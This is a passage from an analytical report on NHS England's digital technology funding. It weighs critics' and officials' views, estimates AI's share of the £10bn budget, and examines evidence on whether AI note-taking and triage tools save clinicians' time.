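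Speed and evidence also conflict less than they seem to. The NHS cannot give every trust a tool on the same day, so it could choose at random which trusts go first and compare them with those still waiting. This would produce randomised evidence with little or no delay. The trusts named in the July release include several that are expanding their own successful pilots. Starting with keen trusts is sensible, but the NHS may not learn much about other trusts from their results.

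Some of the strongest support for The BMJ comes from researchers who are evaluating the rollout. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, the protocol for a study at several sites, states that the NHS is adopting ambient voice technology (AVT) rapidly "without robust independent evidence on its productivity impact". It adds that such evidence is also lacking on AVT's cost-effectiveness and on how saved time turns into better services. This seems to conflict with the March plan, in which officials treated the productivity case as proven. The researchers and officials may have meant different things by productivity, since AVT could save a doctor ten minutes in a clinic without increasing the number of patients seen.

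According to The BMJ's editorial, much of the programme's gain should come from the triage tool and ambient voice technology (AVT). In the March plan, however, officials expected the savings to come mainly from AVT, better use of electronic patient records and workflow automation. If the plan is still a good guide, The BMJ may have overestimated the triage tool's contribution.

### The King's Fund and other cautious supporters

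The view of the King's Fund, a health charity and think tank, falls between those of NHS England and The BMJ. Responding to the July announcement, Pritesh Mistry, a fellow there, said the plans "could help turbo charge improvements" in how the NHS uses technology. The King's Fund found the promise to link the programmes to evaluation and real-time measurement "particularly welcome", and called the government's step-by-step approach sensible. But Mistry said there was still limited evidence of how much the NHS could realistically improve its productivity.

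Mistry therefore agrees with The BMJ about the state of the evidence and with NHS England about what to do next. He asked for quick, open evaluation rather than a wait for trials, so that the NHS can change course if a tool works less well than hoped. His support depends on NHS England publishing bad results as well as good ones.

Other health bodies reacted similarly. The Royal College of Nursing's chief nurse, Lynn Woolsey, thought the changes to the App might prove important, according to a Guardian report excerpted by Patient Safety Learning (2026), but she warned of "overly optimistic assessments" of AI's productivity benefits. She was concerned that staff would lose time correcting flawed work, and wanted assurance that tools such as AVT are accurate and keep patients' information confidential.

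A month earlier, MPs had complained more broadly about optimism in *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report on digital government by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The report named hype as one of four barriers to reform, citing a supposed saving of £45 billion a year from digitisation across the public sector. The MPs thought such figures damaged the government's credibility and showed civil servants that over-optimism is rewarded more than honesty.

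The Health Foundation wants a long-term strategy for AI as a whole. Its deputy director of policy, Tim Horton, told Pulse that without one the NHS risks adopting AI piecemeal and "struggling to achieve benefits at scale". The foundation had spoken to more than 50 senior people in the NHS, universities and industry, who broadly agreed that the lack of a strategy was holding AI back. Its polling found that only 49% of the public would be willing to use My NHS GP, the App feature that the triage tool is meant to become. If the rest keep phoning, practices will have to run both phone lines and the App.

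### Basic IT, staff and time first

People who put the basics first can point to a long record of missed targets. In 2013 Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, told the NHS to go paperless by 2018. In July 2025 the NHS was still spending £230 million a year on paper records, according to the Fabian Society's *Anatomy of Success* (2026). The society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party, favours digital reform but considers public wariness understandable.

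The King's Fund's *Infrastructure for innovation* reports that ward staff who like the idea of AI have computers that crash, internet connections that drop and equipment too old to run the new tools. Poor equipment adds to their work and reduces their enthusiasm, and slow logins can take more time than an AI tool saves.

Training is another weak point. In a survey reported by NHS England, 44% of staff said they had received no further training on their electronic patient record system after joining their organisation. NHS England also cites evidence that regular training can free up 50 to 60 minutes of clinical time a week. This would not require a new AI product, but wards would need cover while staff train.

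Jon Hoeksma, chief executive of the research firm Future Health Intelligence, was worried about how much the NHS was trying to change at once. Commenting on the March plan, he said officials wanted "two dramatic pivots simultaneously". The first was to put half of the £2.5 billion for Frontline Productivity, the programme line that includes AVT, into community services, although 95% of national investment had previously gone to acute hospitals. The second was to stop buying technology assets and spend half of the investment on changing how services work.

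Hoeksma didn't oppose either change, but he said both would take time and new methods in an NHS that was short of money and had made deep cuts to its digital staff. "The bet on digital has never been higher," he concluded. Officials shared his concern and considered staffing cuts a bigger threat than the technology. Their plan warned that its ambitions "may not be deliverable".

Segal, Allen and colleagues apply a similar argument to AVT. They call AI note-taking "digital morphine" in the title of a 2026 editorial in BMJ Digital Health, and describe it as "symptomatic relief for a broken system". The comparison is a good one, though relief still matters to a doctor who would otherwise be typing notes at nine in the evening. The BMJ's *AI in the NHS* (2025) carried the subtitle "let's focus on the basics first".

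After the 2025 Budget, industry and healthcare leaders complained that NHS technology funding was too restrictive, was concentrated on approved platforms such as the NHS App and the Federated Data Platform, and did not deal with core problems. Computer Weekly's *More tech funding is coming, promises NHS England's chief clinical information officer* reports these complaints and Price-Forbes's reply. He said community services would get more money and local organisations would have more power over how to spend it. He also said the NHS could not "just rip and replace" what it had already bought and should concentrate on making it work better.

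Suppliers would like the NHS to have a wider choice of products to buy, so their complaint is partly self-interested. But Price-Forbes's promise of local control fits poorly with Gill's plan to make three Federated Data Platform tools compulsory.

NHS England's leaders accept much of the criticism of past projects. In May 2026 Mackey called the NHS's record on introducing EPRs "really poor" and said it had overpaid, according to *The NHS local technology spend report* (2026) by the consultancy Baringa. Mackey had personally signed off every new EPR launch since autumn 2025, after serious incidents at hospitals in Sheffield and Nottingham. Baringa also reports that trusts in three regions had delayed or incomplete EPR installations when the previous national programme closed in March 2026. Frontline Productivity must now fund both the completion of these installations and new AI tools.

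### Where the 9% figure comes from

The widely repeated claim that only 9% of NHS technology spending drives transformation also comes from the Baringa report, where the figure is 9.6%. Baringa analysed suppliers' invoices to 107 English trusts for the financial years 2022-23 to 2025-26 and sorted the suppliers into three groups.

| Supplier group | What it includes | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
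| Core estate | EPRs, infrastructure, cyber security, basic imaging | 63.9% |
| Back office | Finance, human resources, estates, facilities, training | 26.5% |
| "True left shift enablers" | AI, telehealth, remote monitoring, population health, patient engagement | 9.6% |

"Left shift" is health-service jargon for moving care out of hospital and towards prevention. The 9.6% covers only spending with suppliers of certain kinds of product, which is a narrow definition of transformation. A hospital that replaces paper with its first EPR has changed a great deal, but Baringa counts the cost as core estate. Baringa sorts spending by supplier, so an AI note-taking feature from an EPR company would probably count as core estate too.

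Baringa's figure covers trusts' past purchases from outside suppliers and is not a share of the £10 billion. It leaves out national programmes and trusts' own IT staff. Trusts' total IT spending was £4.1 billion, according to Digital Health News' *NHS trusts' IT spend rises by 9% to £4.1bn in 2025*. The 9% in that headline is a growth rate and is unrelated to Baringa's figure.

Baringa's breakdown also suggests a lower share. Its yearly figures for AI, remote monitoring, telehealth and population health add up to about £134 million over the four years, just under 3% of the roughly £4.67 billion the same trusts spent in total. The breakdown omits patient engagement, which may explain the gap, but spending on it would have to be more than twice that of the other four categories combined. The share was probably small, between 3% and 10%. Baringa has a commercial interest because it advises NHS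 England and health technology companies on investment.

The 9.6% figure, even if reliable, would not show whether basics should come first. Baringa presents it as evidence that the NHS neglects new kinds of care. Someone who wants better basics could answer that nine-tenths of the money already goes on core systems and administration, and the computers still crash. That may mean the basics need more money, or that the NHS has spent the money badly.

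### The four questions that divide them

The BMJ's demand for medicine-style tests and the complaint that AI is crowding out basic IT are both more serious if a large share of the £10 billion goes to AI. If the share is small, the tests would apply to a modest part of the programme, and the complaint about basic IT would be much weaker.

Mackey's case that the tools will work at scale rests on trials, often at places that wanted the technology. The BMJ, The King's Fund and the Royal College of Nursing all doubt that such results show what an ordinary trust will gain. Triage tools must also be judged on safety, because a tool that shortens phone queues could still miss a heart attack.

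Ministers cited an estimated £41 billion in benefits to show that the programme is worth its cost. Heneghan and Jefferson objected that outsiders could not examine the modelling behind this estimate, which is a separate matter from whether the total is too high.

Hoeksma doubts that the NHS can deliver the programme, even if every trial result is correct, because a good tool is of little use to a trust without the staff to install it. Officials think they can build that capacity during the rollout, but their critics want to see it in place before the rollout proceeds.

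## How the money is divided and what share goes to AI

The government does not appear to have published a figure for AI's share of the £10 billion. A rough estimate based on the published sums is about 10%, or £1 billion over three years, but the share could be as low as 2% or as high as 24%.

Members of both Houses of Parliament have asked about AI funding. A week after the Spending Review, Lord Taylor of Warwick asked whether the government had allocated money to AI in the NHS, particularly for diagnosis, and what proportion of NHS funding this was. Baroness Merron, a health minister, replied on 1 July 2025 that some money had gone to AI diagnostics but that "the full proportion of allocated NHS funding is not held" (Department of Health and Social Care, *Diagnosis*, 2025).

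Ministers gave no figure in 2026 either. In January, Zubir Ahmed, another health minister, said DHSC had not estimated the cost of monitoring AI triage in the NHS App (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS*, 2026). Later that month, he said the department had not assessed the cost of using AI to predict A&E demand, and that individual trusts decide whether to adopt such tools (Department of Health and Social Care, *Accident and Emergency Departments*, 2026). When an MP asked in March how much the government had allocated to AI in radiotherapy, Stephen Kinnock replied that local systems "are able to spend money" on it (Department of Health and Social Care, *Radiotherapy*, 2026).

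These answers suggest that the figure is missing because nobody in government has had to add up the AI spending. Trusts choose and buy many AI tools themselves, and DHSC plans its technology budget by programme. NHS England gave no sums for the AI tools in its July 2026 release. In August it published the programme's expected benefits by line, but not the costs.

### The leaked plan of March 2026

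The fuller of the two available breakdowns is in an unpublished delivery plan that Digital Health News reported on 18 March 2026. DHSC and NHS England planned to spend £7.4 billion by 2030 on seven new programmes. The plan was provisional, and the Treasury had not yet approved it.

| Programme | Main contents | Planned spending | Share of £7.4bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline Productivity | AVT, better use of EPRs, workflow automation | £2.5bn | 34% |
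| Patient-facing services | NHS App, triage, booking, screening, pharmacy services | Up to £2.5bn | 34% |
| Transforming and Connecting Care | Single Patient Record, genomics, links between systems | £1.1bn | 15% |
| Core Infrastructure | Replacing old systems, single sign-on, cloud, Microsoft software | £617m | 8% |
| Cyber Improvement | National cyber security | £279m | 4% |
| One Digital | Not described | £148m | 2% |
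| Establishing Operational Excellence | Data services, automation, decision support | £138m | 2% |

The seven sums add up to £7.28 billion, about £120 million short of the total. Rounding could account for the whole gap, since Digital Health News gave the three largest sums only to the nearest £100 million.

AVT is funded under Frontline Productivity and the AI triage tool under patient-facing services. These two budget lines total about £5 billion, or 68% of the plan, but AI's share is smaller because much of what they pay for is ordinary IT.

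Frontline Productivity began on 1 April 2026 to succeed Frontline Digitisation, a £2 billion programme to get EPRs into trusts, according to Digital Health News' *Interim leadership revealed for NHS Frontline Productivity plan*. NHS England had shown technology companies slides about it in December 2025. Digital Health News' *Details of NHS digital productivity programme leaked online* describes a catalogue from which local organisations would choose. It includes AVT, digital medicines, uses of the Federated Data Platform, support for voluntary organisations, and improvements to EPRs, some of which involve AI. The programme also pays for cyber security, infrastructure and help with changing how staff work.

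The patient-facing line is just as mixed. NHS England divides it into five themes: care at home and in the community, access and triage, planned care, prevention, and a "health companion" that covers tasks such as viewing test results and registering with a GP. Much of this is useful but routine, such as changes that should reduce the time pharmacists spend on referrals and end the need for hospitals to post prescriptions. Even the access and triage theme includes self-referral for cancer and mental health patients, which an ordinary online form can handle.

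### The capital breakdown of July 2026

The only official breakdown of spending covers capital. On 8 July 2026, the day the Department of Health and Social Care published its capital plan, an MP asked how the department would divide the £4.4 billion for digital infrastructure. Its reply of 16 July, *NHS* (2026), gives a slightly higher total of £4,467 million for the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30.

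| Programme or service | Capital | Leaked total for the same programme | Capital as a share of leaked total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Services | £1,059m | None | |
| Patient-facing services | £1,015m | Up to £2.5bn | 41% |
| Frontline Productivity | £801m | £2.5bn | 32% |
| Transforming and Connecting Care | £440m | £1.1bn | 40% |
| Digital Diagnostics Capability | £339m | None | |
| Core Infrastructure | £337m | £617m | 55% |
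| Federated Data Platform | £204m | None | |
| Health Data Research Service | £169m | None | |
| Establishing Operational Excellence | £65m | £138m | 47% |
| Cyber Improvement | £36m | £279m | 13% |
| One Digital | £2m | £148m | 1% |
| **Total** | **£4,467m** | | |

The largest line, Live Services, pays for systems the NHS already runs. It accounts for almost a quarter of the capital, more than Frontline Productivity. The two lines that contain AVT and AI triage make up 41% of the capital, compared with 68% of the leaked plan.

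Part of the reason is how suppliers charge for software. Trusts usually pay for AVT through an annual licence for each clinician, according to Baringa, and an annual licence is normally a revenue cost. The leaked slides also described Frontline Productivity as less dependent on capital than its predecessor. The capital figures therefore leave out much of the spending on AI.

The Digital Diagnostics Capability budget line may well include AI that reads scans, but DHSC gave only its name and amount. The money could equally pay for laboratory systems or for sharing images between hospitals. The Health Data Research Service will give approved researchers a single secure way to access linked NHS data. Some of them will use the data to develop AI, but the service itself only provides data.

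### Why £10 billion, £7.4 billion and £4.5 billion differ

The three totals cover different years and different kinds of spending.

| Total | Period | Kind of money | Cost of running existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £10bn | Three years to March 2029 | Capital and revenue | Probably included |
| £7.4bn | March 2026 to 2030 | Probably both | Mostly left out |
| £4.5bn | Four years to March 2030 | Capital only | Capital part included |

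The £7.4 billion almost certainly includes revenue as well as capital, since each of its seven lines is larger than the capital for the same programme. Subtracting the capital leaves about £4.6 billion. But the plan covered new programmes and had no separate line for existing national systems. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Social Services* (2026), Karin Smyth put the cost of operating, supporting and upgrading those systems at about £1 billion a year.

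The £10 billion seems to cover both new programmes and existing systems. The Department of Health and Social Care gave more than £6 billion of revenue funding alongside the capital, for a total of about £10.5 billion. Subtracting £7.3 billion for the seven programmes leaves £3.2 billion for the four lines missing from the leaked plan: live services, the Federated Data Platform, digital diagnostics and the research service. Their capital is £1.8 billion, so the other £1.4 billion is revenue.

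That looks like too little. If live services cost £1 billion a year and about £265 million of that is capital, they need around £735 million of revenue funding a year, or £2.2 billion over three years. This is £0.8 billion more than the money available, and it excludes the cost of running the Federated Data Platform.

The gap probably exists because the leaked plan ran to 2030, while the government's revenue figure stops in March 2029. If a quarter of the plan's revenue was for 2029-30, about £1.1 billion of it falls outside the government's £6 billion. Excluding that amount leaves enough for live services and roughly £350 million for the other three lines. The totals can therefore be reconciled, although DHSC has not confirmed this explanation.

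The budget for Frontline Productivity is less certain. The leaked plan allocated it £2.5 billion, but Smyth said in April 2026 that NHS England planned to invest about £2 billion with care providers through the programme. Her figure may cover three years rather than four, since three-quarters of £2.5 billion is about £1.9 billion. It may also exclude money that NHS England will spend centrally, or ministers may have cut the budget after the leak.

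The list of programmes also changed. The leaked plan and NHS England's August page both have seven lines, but the August page lists the Federated Data Platform in place of One Digital. NHS England also wrote that "the bulk" of the lines receiving the money are in its national technology portfolio, but did not say where the rest are or how much they get. Nobody outside government can fully account for the £10 billion from these papers.

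### The £200 million for ambient voice technology

The only sum for an AI tool in either breakdown is £200 million for AVT. In the leaked plan, officials committed it for the first year of a national rollout (2026-27). It is 2.7% of the £7.4 billion and 2% of the £10 billion.

Both percentages compare one year of spending on AVT with several years of spending on everything else. Trusts pay for licences annually, so the cost will continue for as long as clinicians use the tools. If the NHS spent £200 million on AVT every year, the total would reach £600 million by March 2029, or 6% of the £10 billion. Spending could rise as more departments join. HSJ's *A&E and outpatients first to get AI scribe funding* reports that these departments would get the first batch of central money, so wards and community services would come later.

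AVT also takes a much larger share of Frontline Productivity's first-year budget. Baringa estimates that budget at £500 million, which would put AVT's share at 40%. Baringa dates the budget to 2025-26 but presumably means 2026-27, because the programme did not start until April 2026.

The proportion may be higher in some regions. Baringa understands that the programme is prioritising AVT and cyber security, and that some regions have split the money 80:20 in favour of AVT. If every region put 80% of its share into AVT, the first-year cost would be £400 million, twice the sum in the leaked plan. That seems unlikely as a national average, since the programme must also pay for many other things.

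Central money may not cover the full cost. The leaked slides described "matched funding", which normally means that a trust has to contribute its own money. If so, trusts would pay the extra from their ordinary budgets, and total NHS spending on AVT could be well above £200 million a year. However, Baringa reported that trusts did not expect their Frontline Productivity money until the third quarter of the financial year, so some of the first year's £200 million may arrive late or go unspent.

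Even so, £200 million would be a large increase. Baringa estimates that trusts across England spent £10.9 million in 2025-26 on "AI-first" products, which they buy mainly for their AI. The leaked plan would provide about 18 times that amount in a single year for one type of tool.

### How the definition of AI changes the answer

Baringa's figure is so small partly because it leaves out AI features inside larger products such as EPRs. Excluding them is reasonable for identifying which trusts have deliberately chosen AI. But if trusts buy AVT from their EPR suppliers, Baringa's measure of AI spending could fall while use of AI rises.

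On Baringa's narrow definition, spending rose from £7.4 million in 2022-23 to £29.4 million in 2023-24, during the excitement that followed ChatGPT, and then fell to £8.1 million. Baringa thinks many pilots never led to regular contracts. It scaled these national estimates up from about half of England's trusts, so a few large purchases could have changed them a lot.

Implementation costs also make it harder to define AI spending. Suppose a trust spends £400,000 on AVT licences, £300,000 on connecting the tool to its EPR and £300,000 on training. AI's share of the £1 million is 40% if only the licences count, but 100% if the trust spent the rest only because of AVT and that spending counts too. In the leaked plan, officials wanted half of the investment to go on changing how services work, so including or excluding such costs could easily double or halve an estimate of AI's share. Officials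 did not say whether the £200 million was for licences alone.

A wider definition also counts AI in other programme lines. NHS England says Establishing Operational Excellence will use AI and automation to support staff, speed up diagnostics and manage the flow of patients. Core Infrastructure includes Microsoft software, so it probably pays for at least some of Copilot. It also includes process automation, but not all automation is AI. For example, a program that copies a patient's address from one system to another may follow a few fixed rules.

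The cyber security line includes AI that saves analysts time on routine work such as monitoring threats. DHSC says the Federated Data Platform is piloting AI to reduce paperwork. Counting the full budget of every programme that includes some AI would overstate AI's share of the leaked plan, putting it above 80%, because the whole national cyber security budget would count as AI spending due to one tool for analysts.

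### An estimate of AI's share

A better method is to add up the parts of each line that are likely to be AI. The estimates below cover the three years to March 2029 and assume even spending, so they use three-quarters of each four-year sum. The access and triage theme is one of five in the patient-facing line, so it is counted as one-fifth of that line, or £375 million, though its real budget could be quite different.

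The "other lines" are Core Infrastructure, Establishing Operational Excellence and the capital for digital diagnostics, which total about £820 million over three years. The estimates exclude cyber security and the Federated Data Platform, where AI seems to be a minor part of the spending.

| Assumption | AVT | Triage | Other lines | Total | Share of £10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the £200m in the leaked plan | £200m | £0 | £0 | £200m | 2% |
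| AVT costs £200m every year | £600m | £0 | £0 | £600m | 6% |
| As above, plus half of the triage theme and a quarter of the other lines | £600m | £190m | £210m | £1.0bn | 10% |
| As above, but all of the triage theme and all of the other lines | £600m | £375m | £820m | £1.8bn | 18% |
| As above, but AVT costs £400m a year | £1.2bn | £375m | £820m | £2.4bn | 24% |

The 10% estimate is the most plausible. The 2% estimate depends on central funding for AVT stopping after a year and on triage and Copilot costing nothing. The 18% and 24% estimates count single sign-on and the replacement of old systems as AI. But the fractions in the middle row are guesses, and the price of Copilot alone, which NHS England's July release doesn't give, could shift the result by several percentage points.

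An AI share of about a tenth weakens the complaint that AI is crowding out basic IT, at least for the programme as a whole, because the NHS would be spending roughly nine times as much on everything else, including networks, records and security. The BMJ's demand for evidence like that for medicines would also apply to only that tenth, although £1 billion is still a great deal to spend on tools that have not had large trials.

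The complaint is stronger when applied to the increase in funding. If all of the AI spending is new, £1 billion is about 30% of the estimated £3.3 billion that the government added to existing technology budgets. A trust that hoped Frontline Productivity would replace its old computers may also find that much of the first year's money has gone to AVT. Baringa has a different concern, that AVT could displace AI for diagnosis and prevention and leave the NHS with "a very expensive dictation system".

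### AI money that may be outside the £10 billion

Other public money goes to AI in the NHS. The AI Diagnostic Fund, which pays for software that reads chest scans, began with £21 million. Merron described the Spending Review money as building on "existing funding" for diagnostic technology, so that initial £21 million was probably separate from the £10 billion. She also described as existing money the £113 million that the AI in Health and Care Award had provided to test AI.

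The UK government did not say which budget supplied the £20 million that the fund received in June 2026. It could be part of the £339 million for digital diagnostics. The £8.1 million for testing new technologies, announced on the same day, is probably outside the technology programme because it comes through the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health research. The two sums total about £28 million, too little to affect the estimate much.

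The £140 million for British AI firms in the October 2026 Budget is larger. Pye reported it as an investment, which is different from a hospital buying a firm's product, so it too is probably separate from the £10 billion. If the NHS later buys from those firms, it will have to pay from its own budgets.

Trusts can also buy AI with their ordinary budgets, as Kinnock's answer on radiotherapy implies. Nobody appears to publish a national total for this spending, and Baringa's estimate covers only its narrow category of AI-first products.

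### The £900 million AI framework

In May 2026, Digital Health News reported a much larger figure. *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework* (2026) describes a £900m agreement set up by NHS Shared Business Services (NHS SBS), which runs purchasing and other office services for NHS organisations. The agreement covers AI for scans, pathology, robotics, prediction and administration, as well as consultancy.

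The £900 million is the value that NHS SBS put on a purchasing framework, and it is best read as a ceiling on orders rather than a budget. A hospital can buy through the framework by holding a small competition between the approved suppliers or, in some cases, by choosing one directly. The hospital has to fund the purchase itself, and the NHS spends nothing through the framework unless hospitals place orders.

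The changes in the framework's value support this reading. An earlier notice, NHS Shared Business Services' *Healthcare AI Solutions (SBS10523)*, valued it at £150 million. By May 2026 the figure was £750 million before VAT, or £900 million with VAT, according to NHS Shared Business Services' *Healthcare AI Solutions* (2026). An approved budget would rarely rise fivefold, but an estimate of possible orders can if the purchasing body expects more demand.

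The framework's dates don't match the technology programme's either. The framework runs from May 2027 to May 2035, so it opens more than a year into the three-year programme and continues for six years after it ends. If organisations spent the £750 million evenly, about £175 million would fall before April 2029. The NHS's part would be smaller, because the wider public sector can use the framework too. The NHS might also pay for some orders from the £10 billion, so adding the two figures could count some money twice.

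Suppliers get no money from the framework until someone places an order, and it is also open to small and medium-sized companies. Marcus Baw, a GP and software engineer, told Digital Health News that the framework was "free money for mega corporations" and that NHS England's spending was out of control. His concern about large suppliers may still prove justified.

These values are a poor guide to spending because frameworks can overlap. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS LPP Clinical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), a notice of a planned purchase, estimates that a second framework will be worth £1.2 billion including VAT over eight years from October 2026. Adding the £900 million gives an AI total of £2.1 billion, about a fifth of the technology programme, but this could count the same purchase twice, since a hospital could buy the same scan-reading software through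 either framework.

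## Whether the AI tools save the time claimed for them

Ambient voice technology (AVT) and Microsoft Copilot probably save NHS staff some time, but less than the figures NHS England quotes. The published result for the AI triage tool is about phone queues and doesn't show whether anybody's workload fell.

Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after studies, in which researchers time a task, introduce the tool and time the task again. This design cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes in the meantime, such as staff getting quicker with practice or winter arriving. A comparison group without the tool lets researchers subtract those changes.

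### AI triage: the Sussex trial

Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, the Sussex practice that tested the triage tool, has four rural sites. NHS England reported a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone and said patient satisfaction had held steady. It did not say how long the trial lasted or how long the queue was at the start, or mention a comparison practice. Stan noted a day later that nobody had yet independently published the 29% figure.

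A 3.5% fall in calls can shorten a phone queue by 29%. In the simplest textbook model, callers ring at random and one receptionist answers them in turn. If the receptionist is busy 90% of the time, about eight people are waiting on average. With 3.5% fewer calls, that average drops below six. A real practice has several receptionists and a rush at 8am, so its numbers would differ, but when receptionists are near capacity, a fall in calls generally shortens the queue by a much larger percentage.

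This is encouraging for patients, because the tool could ease the morning rush even if few people use it. But the 29% is weak evidence about the practice's workload, since patients may simply have moved online. An easy form may even add work by attracting requests from people who would never have waited on the phone.

NHS England also says the tool directs patients to the right care "first time", which cannot be tested by measuring phone queues. The tool may send someone with a heart attack to a pharmacy, or someone with a cold to a GP. A more cautious tool makes fewer dangerous mistakes but more wasteful ones, so a fair test has to report both rates. It also has to follow patients for some days to see who ends up in A&E after the App has recommended self-care.

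Dangerous mistakes are rare, so a small trial can easily miss them. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in a given number of cases, the true rate could still be as high as about three in that number. If 3,000 Sussex patients used the tool and it missed no serious illness, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, the tool would miss 41,000 cases a year if each of the App's 41 million users used it once a year.

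Those inputs are invented. The London stage, with 200,000 patients, could narrow the range considerably if somebody tracks what happens to the patients afterwards. The evaluation by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe could include this data.

### AVT in clinics: the Great Ormond Street study

The claim that AVT lets clinicians spend nearly a quarter more of their time with patients comes from a London study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital. NHS England paid for the study. TORTUS, the British start-up that makes the tool, supplied it free, according to its *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen*. GOSH had been working with TORTUS since 2023, and one member of the evaluation team was also NHS England's national clinical lead for AI, so the evaluators had ties to both the supplier and the funder. They did, however, publish their methods and limitations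 in detail.

GOSH DRIVE, the hospital's innovation unit, published its full report, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in 2026. Clinicians used the technology in 17,452 patient encounters between May 2024 and April 2025. GOSH (2025) counted nine sites in its public summary, although one GP surgery in west London accounts for two of them.

The "quarter" figure comes from a much smaller dataset. Observers sat in on 2,095 appointments with 104 clinicians at five sites and timed them with an app. About half of the appointments took place before the clinicians had AVT and half after. The clinicians had volunteered, and the observers knew which appointments used the tool.

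The main outcome was "direct care", which means talking to, listening to or examining the patient without doing anything else. Its median share of the appointment rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, an increase of 16.5 percentage points. The phrase "nearly a quarter" refers to the relative increase of 23.6%.

But appointments also got shorter, from a median of 18.4 minutes to 16.9. Multiplying medians gives a rough estimate of direct care time, which rose from about 12.9 minutes (70.0% of 18.4) to about 14.6 (86.5% of 16.9). By this estimate, the patient got 1.7 more minutes of the clinician's full attention, an increase of 13–14%.

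The clinicians were already in the room with their patients, so AVT mostly reduced how much they typed there. Many described this as a big improvement. In surveys, patients and parents rated their experience as very good with and without AVT, with no significant difference.

The analysis also excluded work clinicians did after the patient left, which could bias the result in either direction. A doctor who used to finish notes during the appointment and now corrects an AI draft afterwards would appear to have saved time. A doctor who used to write notes in the evening would have saved more time than the observers recorded. One clinician told interviewers that the turnaround for clinic letters had fallen from three weeks to a few days, while another found that fitting the AI summary into the usual template took longer.

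Two earlier stages of the same project suggest that simulations overstate the time saved. With actors playing patients, AVT cut consultation length by 26.3%. In real clinics with 11 GOSH clinicians, the share of time spent on direct care rose from 71% to 80%, but consultations still took about 20 minutes. In the later, larger study, the average reduction per clinician was 5.9%, with a margin of error from 2.1% to 9.6%. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), a simulation of primary care, found a 69.1% cut in time spent on notes but no statistically significant cut in encounter length.

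### AVT in A&E: the St George's pilot

The pilot at St George's Hospital in Tooting that saved clinicians 47 minutes a shift was the A&E part of the GOSH study, though a reader of NHS England's July release would take the two for separate evidence. St George's confirms in *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients* that no other A&E took part. The "quarter", the 47 minutes and the 9,000 extra consultations a day all come from one study of one product.

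At St George's, 24 clinicians used the tool for 4,664 patients between November 2024 and April 2025. The evaluators compared the results with those from the three months before the tool arrived. The number of patients each clinician saw in a shift rose from 9.10 to 10.36, an increase that GOSH DRIVE puts at 13.4%. The time needed for the first clinical note fell by about half, from 12 minutes to six.

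Health economists at the University of York's consultancy calculated the 47 minutes by multiplying a saving of about six minutes a patient by eight patients a shift. Nobody measured the saving over a whole shift. The department counted nine patients a shift, so using eight makes the estimate slightly low. But the calculation leaves out any extra writing or correcting that a quicker first note might lead to later.

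The rise in patients seen is better evidence than the minutes, because it directly counts something the NHS wants more of, but its cause is unclear. The AVT months ran through the winter and the earlier months probably didn't, and a crowded waiting room can make doctors work faster. The pilot left out 66 of the department's 90 staff. Comparing them with the pilot group over the same months would have helped to separate the effect of AVT from that of the season.

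The London Ambulance Service made that kind of comparison for clinicians who assess patients by phone. In April 2025, the 11 AVT users averaged 15 minutes a call and their colleagues 17 minutes, which allowed the users to assess 2.3 patients an hour instead of 2.0. The users may already have been faster before they had the tool. Clover had heard before the study came out that gains outside A&E were "not as profound". The modest change in clinic appointments is consistent with that.

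### What happens when researchers add a comparison group

*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (2025), a rapid review, describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which those who used an AI note-taker cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient. Over the same period, doctors without the tool went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Without this comparison group, the tool would have appeared to save 30 seconds per patient, but subtracting the change among non-users reduces the saving to 12 seconds.

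*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) is a closer match for St George's. It compared encounters with and without AVT among about 10,300 patients and 100 senior doctors in one teaching hospital's emergency department. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found a saving of 72.6 seconds per patient, or 28%. A doctor who used the tool for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes, roughly half the St George's figure.

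*Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?* (Peek, Woodward and colleagues, 2026) describes the first randomised trial of the technology, published in late 2025. One product reduced note-writing time by about 10%, and a second showed no benefit.

| Study | Comparison | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| St George's A&E, 24 clinicians | Earlier months | 52% less, first note only |
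| 19 frequent users, in the rapid review | Before AVT | 29% less |
| 12 dermatologists, in the rapid review | Before AVT | 22% less |
| Teaching hospital emergency department, 100 doctors | Encounters without AVT | 28% less |
| 3,442 doctors, in the rapid review | Doctors without AVT | About 4% less after subtracting their change |
| First randomised trial | Doctors assigned by chance | About 10% less with one product, no benefit with the other |

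The largest savings come from small groups of users whom researchers compared only with their own past performance. Some of the difference may be real, since products and hospitals vary. St George's clinicians spent 12 minutes on a first note, while doctors in the other emergency department spent about four minutes on notes for each patient, so the NHS may have more paperwork to remove. But if a clinician writes eight 12-minute notes a shift, which takes 96 minutes, a 28% saving would be about 27 minutes and a 10% saving about 10 minutes.

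AVT is also improving quickly, so results from 2024 and 2025 may understate what current products can do. Each site in the GOSH evaluation kept the same software version throughout, but later sites got newer versions and better training. Clinicians at one of the first sites were much less willing to recommend the tool than those who joined later. Because the products change so quickly, it is also risky to assume that one supplier's results apply to another's product.

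The evidence on wellbeing is more consistent. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (2026) cites a randomised trial of two AI note-takers, probably the one Peek and colleagues describe. Both products improved doctors' wellbeing scores, and one also reduced how demanding they found their work. In the GOSH study, clinicians reported significantly lower mental workload with AVT. Even if a tool does not shorten clinics much, making them less tiring may be reason enough to buy it for a health service that struggles to keep its doctors.

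Better NHS evidence should come from *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*. Researchers from Cambridge, University College London and the Nuffield Trust published its protocol in October 2026. They plan a quasi-experiment, which compares groups without randomly assigning them, along with interviews and an economic analysis.

### Errors in AI-drafted notes

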